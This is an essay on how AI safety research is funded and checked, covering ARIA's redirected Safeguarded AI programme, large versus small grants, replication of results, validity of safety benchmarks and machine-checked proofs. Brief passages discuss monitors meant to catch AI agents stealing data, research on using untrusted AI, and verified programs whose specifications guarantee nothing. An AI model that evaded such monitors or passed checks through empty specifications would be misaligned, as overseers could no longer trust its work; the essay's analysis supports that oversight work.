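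In a new thesis published in May 2026, ARIA said it made the changes because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, first by helping AI agents write secure software with proofs. In the thesis, Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that this can work, and hopes AI will remove its main limitation, the enormous effort that large proofs require.

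| Part of the programme | Plan in mid-2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids | Wider scope, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Products or pilots in two to four fields by the end of 2027 | Second phase cancelled, new calls on cybersecurity |

### A quick correction or a failed plan?

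Dalrymple's forecast about machine learning has held up well. Within a year, Claude was writing proofs for 123 software libraries without help from an ARIA-funded team. If ARIA had made the award, the winner would have spent much of 2026 hiring people and setting up secure computers while ordinary commercial models overtook its research. ARIA cancelled its biggest planned award within weeks of deciding it was no longer worth making, whereas ARPA-E rarely ends a project.

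Staging helped, because ARIA had not yet committed the £18 million when it cancelled the award. But the first phase didn't work as a seedling is supposed to, because ARIA cancelled over progress outside the programme and might have done so however good the teams' proposals were. In a field that moves this fast, holding back money can be useful even if the early grants reveal nothing.

The way ARIA reached the decision is less reassuring, because a director with the power to redirect a programme didn't realise he could stop part of it until a colleague suggested it. Funders could make stopping easier by asking, before every large call opens and again before it closes, whether they would still launch it today. In June 2025 ARIA was already asking applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research, and how their results would compare with general progress in AI. It could have considered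 those questions itself before anyone began a 50-page proposal.

The applicants lost time because of the delay. Suppose ten teams each put in six months of one person's time, at £100,000 a year. That is £500,000 of work, less than 3% of the award, so cancelling was still clearly right if the award had lost its purpose. It was also kinder than interviewing people for a prize that nobody was likely to win. But the applicants had done what ARIA asked, and strong teams may hesitate to bid again. A fixed payment to everyone who had submitted a serious proposal would have cost little. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, compensation for early termination also made people more willing to explore.

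Cancelling the machine-learning team also left the toolmakers without the group that was going to approve their requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in 2027. The new thesis lists who will maintain the tools as an unresolved question.

The failure of the other assumptions is more serious. If AI can do more than expected, ARIA has less research to fund. But the original plan was to reduce the risks from powerful AI by keeping it behind gatekeepers, which works only if developers and governments go along with it. ARIA says events disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Secure software would limit the damage such AI can do through hacking, but it wouldn't control the AI itself. The redirected programme may well be worth funding, but its safety goal is narrower than the one ARIA announced in 2024.

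It could also run into the same problem again. ARIA says its programmes should achieve things that are unlikely to happen without it, but AI companies are now producing software proofs themselves. The case for ARIA's money is strongest where companies have less reason to invest, such as open tools and better ways for people to check that a specification describes what they want. Even a perfect proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, and as AI takes over the proving, more of the risk will come from errors in the specifications.

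Both readings are partly right. ARIA handled the change in AI capabilities well, if a little late. The political assumption that countries would agree on gatekeepers was a weakness in the design from the start, because a £59 million research programme had very little influence over whether they would. HACMS made no comparable assumption, because its teams could succeed or fail on a helicopter that DARPA and Boeing controlled.

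### What the funded teams have delivered

The most concrete result ARIA describes comes from SAILS, a first-phase applications team led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of how those chains operate, and identified promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. This is useful preparation, but still some way from a verified system that a drug company relies on.

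The theory teams' main product will be a single, dissertation-length definition of the new mathematical languages. ARIA's 2025 timetable set a deadline of September 2026, but in May 2026 the new thesis still described the definition as an aim. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that by September at least seven theory projects had closed and at least 11 were still active. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead active projects, published a paper in April on combining proofs of stability for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. Large systems will need such methods, because a single proof for an entire power grid may be too big to find.

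In late 2026 ARIA's tools had not yet been through anything like the HACMS tests. None of this shows that the programme is behind, because the toolmakers were not due to finish before August 2027 and HACMS also took years to reach its best-known flight.

ARIA has copied those tests for its cybersecurity work. "Blue teams" will build software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, and a central red team will attack each system. The first call closed on 1 July 2026, and by December ARIA had not announced the winners. ARIA accepts applications to a second call at any time and reviews them every quarter, but now warns that it may make no awards in a given round. The red team will probably do most of its work in 2027, the programme's final year.

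## Should safety funders make many small grants or a few large ones?

ARIA planned to give nearly a third of Safeguarded AI's budget to one organisation, then cancelled the award. Coefficient Giving made a much larger commitment in July 2026, promising up to $160 million to Resolution, an alignment non-profit founded only a month earlier, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced grants totalling about £27 million (roughly $36 million) to 60 projects through the Alignment Project. Resolution's founders include the team that ran the Alignment Project, so some of the same people have now tried both approaches. It is too early to compare the research, but the two cases already show a lot about what each approach costs and whom it reaches.

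### Sixty projects from more than 800 applications

The Alignment Project's open call attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 of them, based on criteria such as feasibility, innovation and the team's ability. The shortlisted teams worked with the institute on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects.

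About 7.5% of applicants won a grant, but 59% of those on the shortlist did, so most rejections came at the first cut. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for it, from 10 to 17 September 2025. Spending half an hour on each application would have taken ten people working full-time that week. Half an hour is enough to reject an irrelevant proposal, but a reader could easily misjudge an unfamiliar one, and the careful review came after the first cut, too late to correct the mistake.

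The short first stage saved most applicants a lot of work. If the 700 or so who missed the shortlist each spent two days on the form, that adds up to about six working years. ARIA's 50-page proposals would have taken the same number of people far longer.

The call reached people outside the usual safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. But these eminent professors could probably have found money elsewhere. The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The selection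 may still have been fair, because many of the 42 countries that applications came from may have sent only one or two.

In February the institute and the government both said a second round would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect it. By August the AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. One obvious possibility is that the people who ran the first round had left, but the budget or the institute's priorities may also have changed.

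An open call is much more useful if it happens regularly, because rejected applicants can improve their proposals and researchers from other fields have time to find collaborators. After a single round, the institute has encouraged hundreds of people to think about alignment but has no similar funding to offer most of them.

Payment terms also affect who can use a small grant. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute's Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit with no savings may not be able to.

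### Coefficient Giving's larger, faster grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The foundation believes that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because AI may transform the world within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan.

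The foundation has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. The institute's scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers and engineers.

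Existing grantees have grown as well. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it can't be trusted, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years, more than two and a half times as much per year as Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four. In some cases the foundation's staff encouraged grantees to ask for more, especially for computing and salaries.

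The foundation still makes small grants. In December 2025 it awarded two Canadian professors $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). That is about two-thirds of the average Alignment Project grant, and nearly 400 grants of that size would be needed to match Resolution's.

Resolution's grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. It took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project planned to take eight to ten weeks from the application deadline to a decision, which isn't much longer given that it had hundreds of applications to read. Resolution's grant was probably faster mostly because the funder was negotiating with one well-known team instead of judging strangers. A funder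 could also make a small grant quickly to people it already knows.

Unlike the conditions on a seedling, those on the $52 million depend on Resolution's growth, not its results. Resolution could therefore receive the full $160 million before anyone knows whether its approach works. This is a reasonable risk if results will take years, and Coefficient Giving could judge the founders by their earlier work. But it could also have asked outside researchers to review the first results before releasing the rest of the money.

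### Why put so many people in one organisation?

Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. It wants principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also do so in situations nobody can test. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment, and accepts that all of them could fail.

Its main argument for size is that these lines of research can fill each other's gaps. For example, in debate, an alignment method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Game theory might show that honesty is the winning strategy, but that doesn't help if training never leads the systems to it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how models learn, might show which strategies training can reach. Over three years, separate organisations that share ideas every six months get six exchanges,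 while colleagues who meet every week get about 150.

Close contact may well help, but it doesn't always require a merger. Resolution's best example of such contact is the collaboration between AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small research non-profit, when they were still separate organisations. The founders want more frequent contact than that arrangement allowed. A funder could get some of the same benefit by paying small teams to share an office for a few months. Research on team size doesn't settle the matter, since it compares teams of co-authors, not whole organisations.

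The argument from automation is stronger. Resolution wants AI agents to carry out much of the research, with proofs and experiments as separate checks on their mistakes. This takes good engineers and a lot of paid model use. If the tools and security cost $5 million however many teams use them, ten separate organisations would spend $50 million to get what one large organisation gets for $5 million. Separate teams could share some of the software, as Resolution hopes to do, but secure premises are harder to share. AI companies may also refuse to give an organisation with weak security access to their most advanced models.

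Even so, Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time. Models can already prove theorems and run experiments, but they are worse than the best people at deciding which ones are worth the effort.

Large grants also pay for higher salaries. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at universities and non-profits, though it doesn't try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Higher salaries could bring skilled people from companies into independent research, but they could equally move them from one non-profit to another for higher pay.

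Resolution adds that one large organisation will find it easier to raise money than several small ones. That gives founders a good reason to build one, but it doesn't show that a donor gets more research for the same money.

### Grantmakers run short of time

A small grant can take nearly as long to investigate as a large one. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum post, used this to explain why it might be easier for a known organisation to get $1 million than for an unknown individual to get $10,000. By the commenter's figures, Coefficient Giving made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantmakers worked part-time, made 135, averaging $38,000.

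The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public figures and estimates, shows a similar range for 2025:

| Funder | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

The bulletin's total for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own $351 million, perhaps because the two count different kinds of grant. Coefficient Giving would have to make about 1,700 grants the size of the Alignment Project's to spend $1 billion. That is more than seven times as many as the bulletin counts for 2025. The foundation says that staff time is the main limit on its work, so it has a strong practical reason to prefer large grants, even if smaller ones would produce more research per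 dollar.

### What larger grants bought in other fields

Whether funders should concentrate their money depends on how the value of research grows with grant size. If value grows with the square root of grant size, 100 grants of $1 million produce ten times as much value as one grant of $100 million. If it grows with the square, the single large grant produces 100 times as much value as the 100 small ones.

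Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested whether better-funded researchers have more impact, using Canadian university researchers in three disciplines. They compared each researcher's funding from the national science and engineering council with four measures of impact over four years: papers, citations, citations to the most-cited paper and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar. Those who also had grants from the national health council did no better than those who didn't, and researchers whose funding rose did not reliably have more impact afterwards.

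Better researchers usually win larger grants, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. Large grants still looked less productive, which makes the finding more convincing. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed 92 papers and came to a similar view. Most of the arguments in those papers favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies showed constant or diminishing returns as grants grew.

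This evidence applies best to established professors who have a laboratory, students and a salary, and for whom an extra grant means doing more of what they already do. The Canadian grants were typically worth tens of thousands of dollars a year, so we can't infer from them what happens at $160 million. An assurance team that needs secure computers and access to frontier models may achieve almost nothing until it can afford both, and a great deal once it can. For work like that, one grant that is big enough is better than ten that are too small.

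The same evidence is a good reason to be sceptical of larger grants once a team has what it needs. Doubling a well-equipped organisation's budget is much closer to the Canadian professors' case. It would be useful to know what Redwood or Epoch AI could not have done with half the money, and whether a new team could have done more with the other half.

### The risk of one funder's judgement

By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the money from the listed AI safety funders in 2025. Its giving may more than double in 2026, but its share may fall to a little over half because other funders expect to grow faster. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. These figures are rough, include some money twice, and exclude government grants and companies' own research.

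The downside of relying on one funder is easy to underestimate because its grants may look varied. If a funder makes 60 grants, each with an independent 1% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

Now suppose that the funder chose all 60 because of one theory about how to make AI safe, and the theory has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 2% chance of a breakthrough. If it is wrong, none of them can succeed. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one breakthrough drops to

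0.5 × (1 − 0.98^60) ≈ 35%

If two funders with unrelated theories make 30 grants each, the chance rises to about 40%, so the number of independent judges matters as well as the number of grants. This applies to the Alignment Project because one institute ran the selection of all 60 projects.

Resolution has tried to build some variety into its structure. A handful of research directors will be largely free to choose their own topics and staff, though they will all report to Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. Resolution thinks that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and admits that its own research could narrow too. If its directors disagree, it could explore as many ideas as several small organisations. But they all depend on the same grant, and a director whose ideas Coefficient Giving doubted might struggle to keep them funded in the next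 budget.

Outsiders will also struggle to learn from Coefficient Giving's choices. According to the bulletin, it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. It expects to keep turning down good proposals, but there is no public record of the ideas it considered and rejected. AISI at least has records of more than 800 proposals, including 41 that reached the shortlist and could serve as a comparison group for the winners.

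A large organisation can also take people away from other projects. Resolution acknowledges that it may hire researchers who would otherwise have started new organisations. It doesn't plan to recruit early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and is concerned about their opportunities. The Alignment Project may already have lost out, because AISI promised the project's grantees advice from its alignment team, and several members of that team now work at Resolution.

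### Does more money buy good work?

In the 2023 forum discussion, one commenter doubted that alignment researchers could make less progress with $100 billion a year. The commenter argued that even a wasteful system produces more than a few hobbyists, and that cancer research would have achieved much less with 300 perfectly coordinated people.

Another commenter used cancer research to argue the opposite. Cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than other drugs, perhaps because generous funding keeps weak projects going, so a tenfold cut in funding might do little harm. The commenter worried more that a flood of money would change a field's standards. Typical researchers, not the best ones, decide which papers become popular and eventually who gets grants. If most of them do useless work, they will come to reward it. Clinical trials eventually expose a useless cancer drug, but alignment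 researchers have no equally reliable test.

The point about drug trials is weak, because cancer may be harder to treat than other diseases. A field's size also matters. As a third commenter replied, alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so it was probably far from the point where more money stops helping. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments have since grown about sixfold in two years. The number of experienced researchers can't grow that fast, so the worry about standards is more serious now than it was in 2023.

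The lack of a reliable test matters less for software proofs and for tools that an independent team can test on hidden faults. Funders can expand this work quickly, because bad results will be easy to see. They should be more careful with research that other researchers can judge only by opinion. Resolution hopes that theory will help filter out false progress, but it concedes that its proofs will rest on simplified versions of real systems, so even a correct proof will need experiments to back it up.

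Scarce money can distort research too. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety* argued that people tailor their work to a funder's tastes more when the funder gives out less. If only one applicant in 13 gets funded, as in the Alignment Project, it makes sense to propose whatever the reviewers are known to like. Larger budgets reduce that pressure, but only partly if most of the money still comes from one funder.

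Coefficient Giving spends some of its money trying to increase the supply of good people, through the mathematics institute and *Project Tailwind*. The latter looks for people to found ambitious safety initiatives, using talent scouts and pitch days, and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. If these schemes bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, they enlarge the field, which existing organisations can't do by bidding against each other for the same people. The bounty may mostly reward people for naming friends who would have applied anyway, so the foundation should check how many of its founders were new to AI safety.

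### When the donors' wealth depends on AI

Much of this money comes from people whose wealth rises and falls with AI companies. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, predicted in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that independent scrutiny of these companies would then depend on their market value. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

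In November, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have a lot of their money in AI. Another comment was that safety funding might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. This is only partly reassuring, because people would still use the models already released, and someone would need to test them.

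Having several funders gives an organisation some protection. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, raised over $30 million in 2025 from five main supporters and plans to double its research team to more than 30 people. It argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that a mix of funders helps it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate. It is right about independence, because no single supporter can easily dictate its research. But its finances may be less secure than the number of funders suggests, because its supporters include both of the funders Chen worries about and a fund backed by the AI companies' own industry body.

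Resolution is more exposed because it is starting with one funder, though it plans to find others. Until it does, Coefficient Giving could reduce the risk by paying several years of salaries in advance.

### Small grants without a large staff

Funders can make more small grants through regranting, in which other people choose the recipients. Manifund, an online funding platform that works this way, made 234 grants in 2025 with the equivalent of one full-time employee, and it can pay within days. A bad grant of this size loses little money, so regrantors can back people whom a large foundation would have to investigate for weeks. Resolution's grant also includes a small regranting budget. This saves Coefficient Giving time but adds less independent judgement, because Resolution will naturally favour work that complements its own.

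Lightcone Commons lets several funders use the same evaluators and split the cost of projects they all like, without committing money in advance. It decided its first round of grants in autumn 2026. The funders save time and keep control of their own money, but they may make similar choices if they all defer to the evaluators.

Computing credits are a third option. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models, to support safety research on models with downloadable weights. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests studying whether a model's safety training survives later retraining, and when narrow training causes the kind of broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found. A professor or student who already has a salary could start such an experiment without hiring anyone. For $10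 million, a funder could offer 200 grants of $50,000.

Credits don't cover a researcher's living costs, and a company's credits usually tie the work to the models it offers. They would do more good if a public or charitable funder added a few months' salary and let researchers choose the provider. The Alignment Project combined money and credits in this way, but with larger sums.

A funder can make more small grants without giving up large ones. A tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would pay for nearly three programmes the size of the Alignment Project. If the evidence from other fields holds for assurance, the organisations with the largest grants would lose little from a cut of that size. Coefficient Giving could pay AISI or a university to run a yearly call for proposals and choose the projects. It would then get hundreds of proposals from people it has never met,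 and a second opinion on what is worth funding.

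## How much should a funder spend on new ideas and how much on checking them?

A funder that backs hundreds of unusual ideas will pay for some exciting results that turn out to be wrong. Other researchers can catch many of these by repeating experiments, attacking new defences or checking proofs, but that takes money that could fund more new ideas. Assurance researchers probably do very little checking now, as Navaie's small pilot study suggested.

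### Why surprising results are often wrong

Suppose that for every true idea researchers test, they also test ten false ones, so the odds that any one idea is true are 1 to 10. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Its false-positive rate is its chance of reporting an effect that doesn't. After a positive result,

new odds = old odds × power ÷ false-positive rate

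With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the new odds are 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6 to 1, so the idea has a 62% chance of being true. If a second team repeats the study with the same power and false-positive rate and also gets a positive result, the odds rise 16-fold to 25.6 to 1, or a 96% chance.

The more surprising a result is, the lower its starting odds:

| Odds before the study | Chance it is true after one positive result | After one successful replication |
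|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 1 to 100 | 14% | 72% |

Funders who want breakthroughs will often back ideas in the lower rows, because ideas that could change a field usually seem unlikely to most people in it. A failed replication lowers the chance in the middle row from 62% to 25%, which may still be high enough to justify another attempt.

The formula assumes that the researchers planned one analysis and would have published whatever it showed. If they try five independent analyses and report only the best, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 23%. Statistical power also rises, to almost 100%, but the chance that the reported result is true falls from 62% to 31%.

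It also assumes that the two teams make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of all false positives come from faults in shared data or code, which give the same wrong answer every time. A second team that reuses the data and code and gets the same result should raise its confidence only from 62% to 71%. One such fault is data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the data used to train a model. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites a count of 648 papers with this error.

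### What happens when researchers repeat published work

In 2019, DARPA began funding SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated the work behind 164 of these papers with new data. For about 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

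Many of the effects that failed to replicate could still be real but smaller than the first team estimated. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but less chance of detecting a smaller one. For example, a study of about 330 people has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions.

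Selective reporting is probably part of the explanation. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of all claims were statistically significant. Even if every idea in those papers had been true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would have been significant.

Earlier projects had similar results. The New York Times (2026) reports that researchers matched the original results for 39 of 100 psychology papers and for fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments.

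Reproduction, which means rerunning the original analysis on the original data, is cheaper. It can catch mistakes in the analysis but not faults in the data. In SCORE, reproduction gave at least roughly the same answer for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The figure was 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful teams may be more willing to share, so sharing may not have caused the whole difference.

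AI researchers share code and data more often than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers at five conferences with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. It uses an earlier estimate that researchers can reproduce 86% of such papers, but only 33% of those that share just data. The trend may since have reversed, because *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports a recent fall in the share of papers with accessible code at leading conferences.

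*ReproBridge* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun 1,463 results from 36 papers that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had selected as Spotlights. For about 70% of the results, the new number was compatible with the published one. The rest included real disagreements as well as runs that failed or needed too much computing.

This was a favourable sample, since only 241 of the 742 Spotlight papers had code and weren't purely theoretical. The researchers drew 50 papers at random, then also dropped four that needed closed models and four that needed too much computing. Those criteria would exclude a lot of assurance research. If a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it exactly.

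### Do safety tests measure safety?

A reproducible test may still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is how well a test represents the quality it is supposed to measure. Most of the papers defined that quality, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often covered disputed concepts such as harmlessness. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave any evidence of validity.

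Alignment benchmarks made up just 8% of the sample, and pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a later review of roughly 210 safety benchmarks, found similar problems. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 68%, the model gave a single reply to an isolated prompt. A test like that can't show what an agent will do after hours of work with access to a company's files.

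Safety scores may also reflect how capable a model is. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Part of this correlation may reflect real gains in safety, since a more capable model may understand its instructions better. But a developer could also report progress on safety after only training a more capable model, and a funder could mistake this for a successful grant.

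Small teams can do this sort of checking cheaply because they can often use published papers and existing scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree when the benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing and differ when they are not. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported one of its authors, so safety funders already pay for some criticism of safety tests. The paper acknowledges that opponents of safety evaluation could use its findings, though it aims to improve the tests.

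### What a mistake costs

If researchers wrongly believe that a monitor catches AI agents trying to steal data, a developer may let those agents work unsupervised. That mistake could do more harm than a false finding that a new training trick makes a chatbot slightly more helpful, which may lead a company to waste some computing.

Take a monitor with a 62% chance of working after one positive study. Suppose that relying on a monitor that doesn't work would cost £10 million, shelving one that works would cost £2 million, and a replication costs £0.3 million. If the developer relies on the monitor only after a successful replication, the chance of relying on a bad one falls from 38% to 2%. The replication will also wrongly fail a good monitor 12% of the time. The expected gain is

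(0.365 × £10 million) − (0.123 × £2 million) − £0.3 million ≈ £3.1 million

If relying on a bad result would cost only £0.5 million, the same replication would lose about £0.4 million. A funder should therefore choose which results to check based on who will rely on them and what happens if they are wrong, as well as how surprising they are.

Many safety claims also depend on a test finding nothing, and the main danger then is low power, meaning that the test is likely to miss a real problem. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. If a test would detect the ability 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result reduces that chance to 5%. If evaluators have only a few days and their test would detect the ability 40% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate, a clean result reduces it only to 14%. Repeating the weak test may not help much, because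 it could miss the ability for the same reason each time.

### Paying people to check

Requiring grantees to release their code and data is probably the cheapest option. A funder could hold back the last payment until someone outside the team has rerun the main result. Some tests of dangerous capabilities are too risky to publish, but the funder could still give the files to an approved checker. Another team can also look for data leakage and other faults that a simple rerun would not reveal.

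Replication grants pay a different team to repeat a result with new data or another model. Researchers have little reason to do this unprompted, since reviewers who mark down very novel proposals don't necessarily want replications either. Tyner and colleagues also describe a research culture that rewards novel, interesting findings and discourages error correction. Sparse autoencoders would have been a good candidate for replication. Before companies applied them to large models, training them several times on the same data might have shown how much their features varied between runs.

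A funder can't replicate every result, but it can ask people to forecast which ones will hold up. In SCORE, groups of people using discussion or prediction markets were right about 76% to 78% of the time with the best measure. None of the three automated systems was consistently effective. These forecasts were about social science, and assurance researchers might do worse on methods that are only a year old. Forecasts are still useful for choosing among results that matter equally, because a funder learns most from a replication when its outcome is uncertain.

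Shared test beds spread the cost of checking over many projects. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offers funding for open-source tools and basic research on AI agents. ARIA also plans a third part of the programme, the Arena, where people will try to break the tools and test the research in a live environment, according to fundsforNGOs. *ARIA Scaling Trust* (2026) says ARIA will fund it through a separate call. Separate funding gives the Arena's operators less reason to make the tests easy for the teams that build the tools. But a fault in the Arena could affect every project that uses it, so some results would still need testing elsewhere.

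Funders can also pay a team to attack a claim. In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA offered £20 million in total. Three to six building teams would get roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, and one red team would get about £2–3 million. ARIA won't let the same organisation do both jobs. The red team can watch the builders throughout each eight-week cycle, but has only one week to attack what they have built.

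If six teams finish together, the red team will have less than one working day for each system, unless it can attack several at once. The HACMS attackers had six weeks. Surviving such a short attack isn't a very demanding test, even though AI agents will make attacks faster and the red team can prepare while the others build. ARIA could measure how demanding the test is by hiding known faults in some of the software. If the red team finds eight out of ten, its chance of finding a fault of that kind is about 80%.

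### When a computer checks the proof

Machine-checked proof is making it much cheaper to verify mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The first human proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

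*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to convert a 166-page OpenAI paper into Lean, compared with 17 hours for OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the time saved, because the first figure counts hours of labour and the second counts elapsed time, however many computers ran at once. But mathematicians outside AI companies can already benefit. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to check their own papers.

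EconoTimes reports that the software proofs Anthropic and Theorem published in October took a few weeks. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a mathematical statement about every input up to a set size. Claude then wrote a proof, and a small trusted program checked it. Anthropic also released specifications for some software that it couldn't prove safe, and invited others to verify the work. An outside checker mainly needs to confirm that the mathematical statement and the model of the computer are right.

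Checking that a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper can be surprisingly hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample to the two-line version. Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the paper's theorem.

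Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume that a computer had checked the whole proof.

Software has the same problem. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple coding problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% linked such a guarantee to anything defined in the separate specification. The verifier was working correctly. Vempaty and colleagues had reproduced another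 group's method, and its prompt included no instruction to write these guarantees.

They also built a system that required the link. Of the programs that passed, 11% on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are an obvious cause, though some of these failures may have had others. For example, the specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list might require only a proof that the answer isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program could return 0 and still pass.

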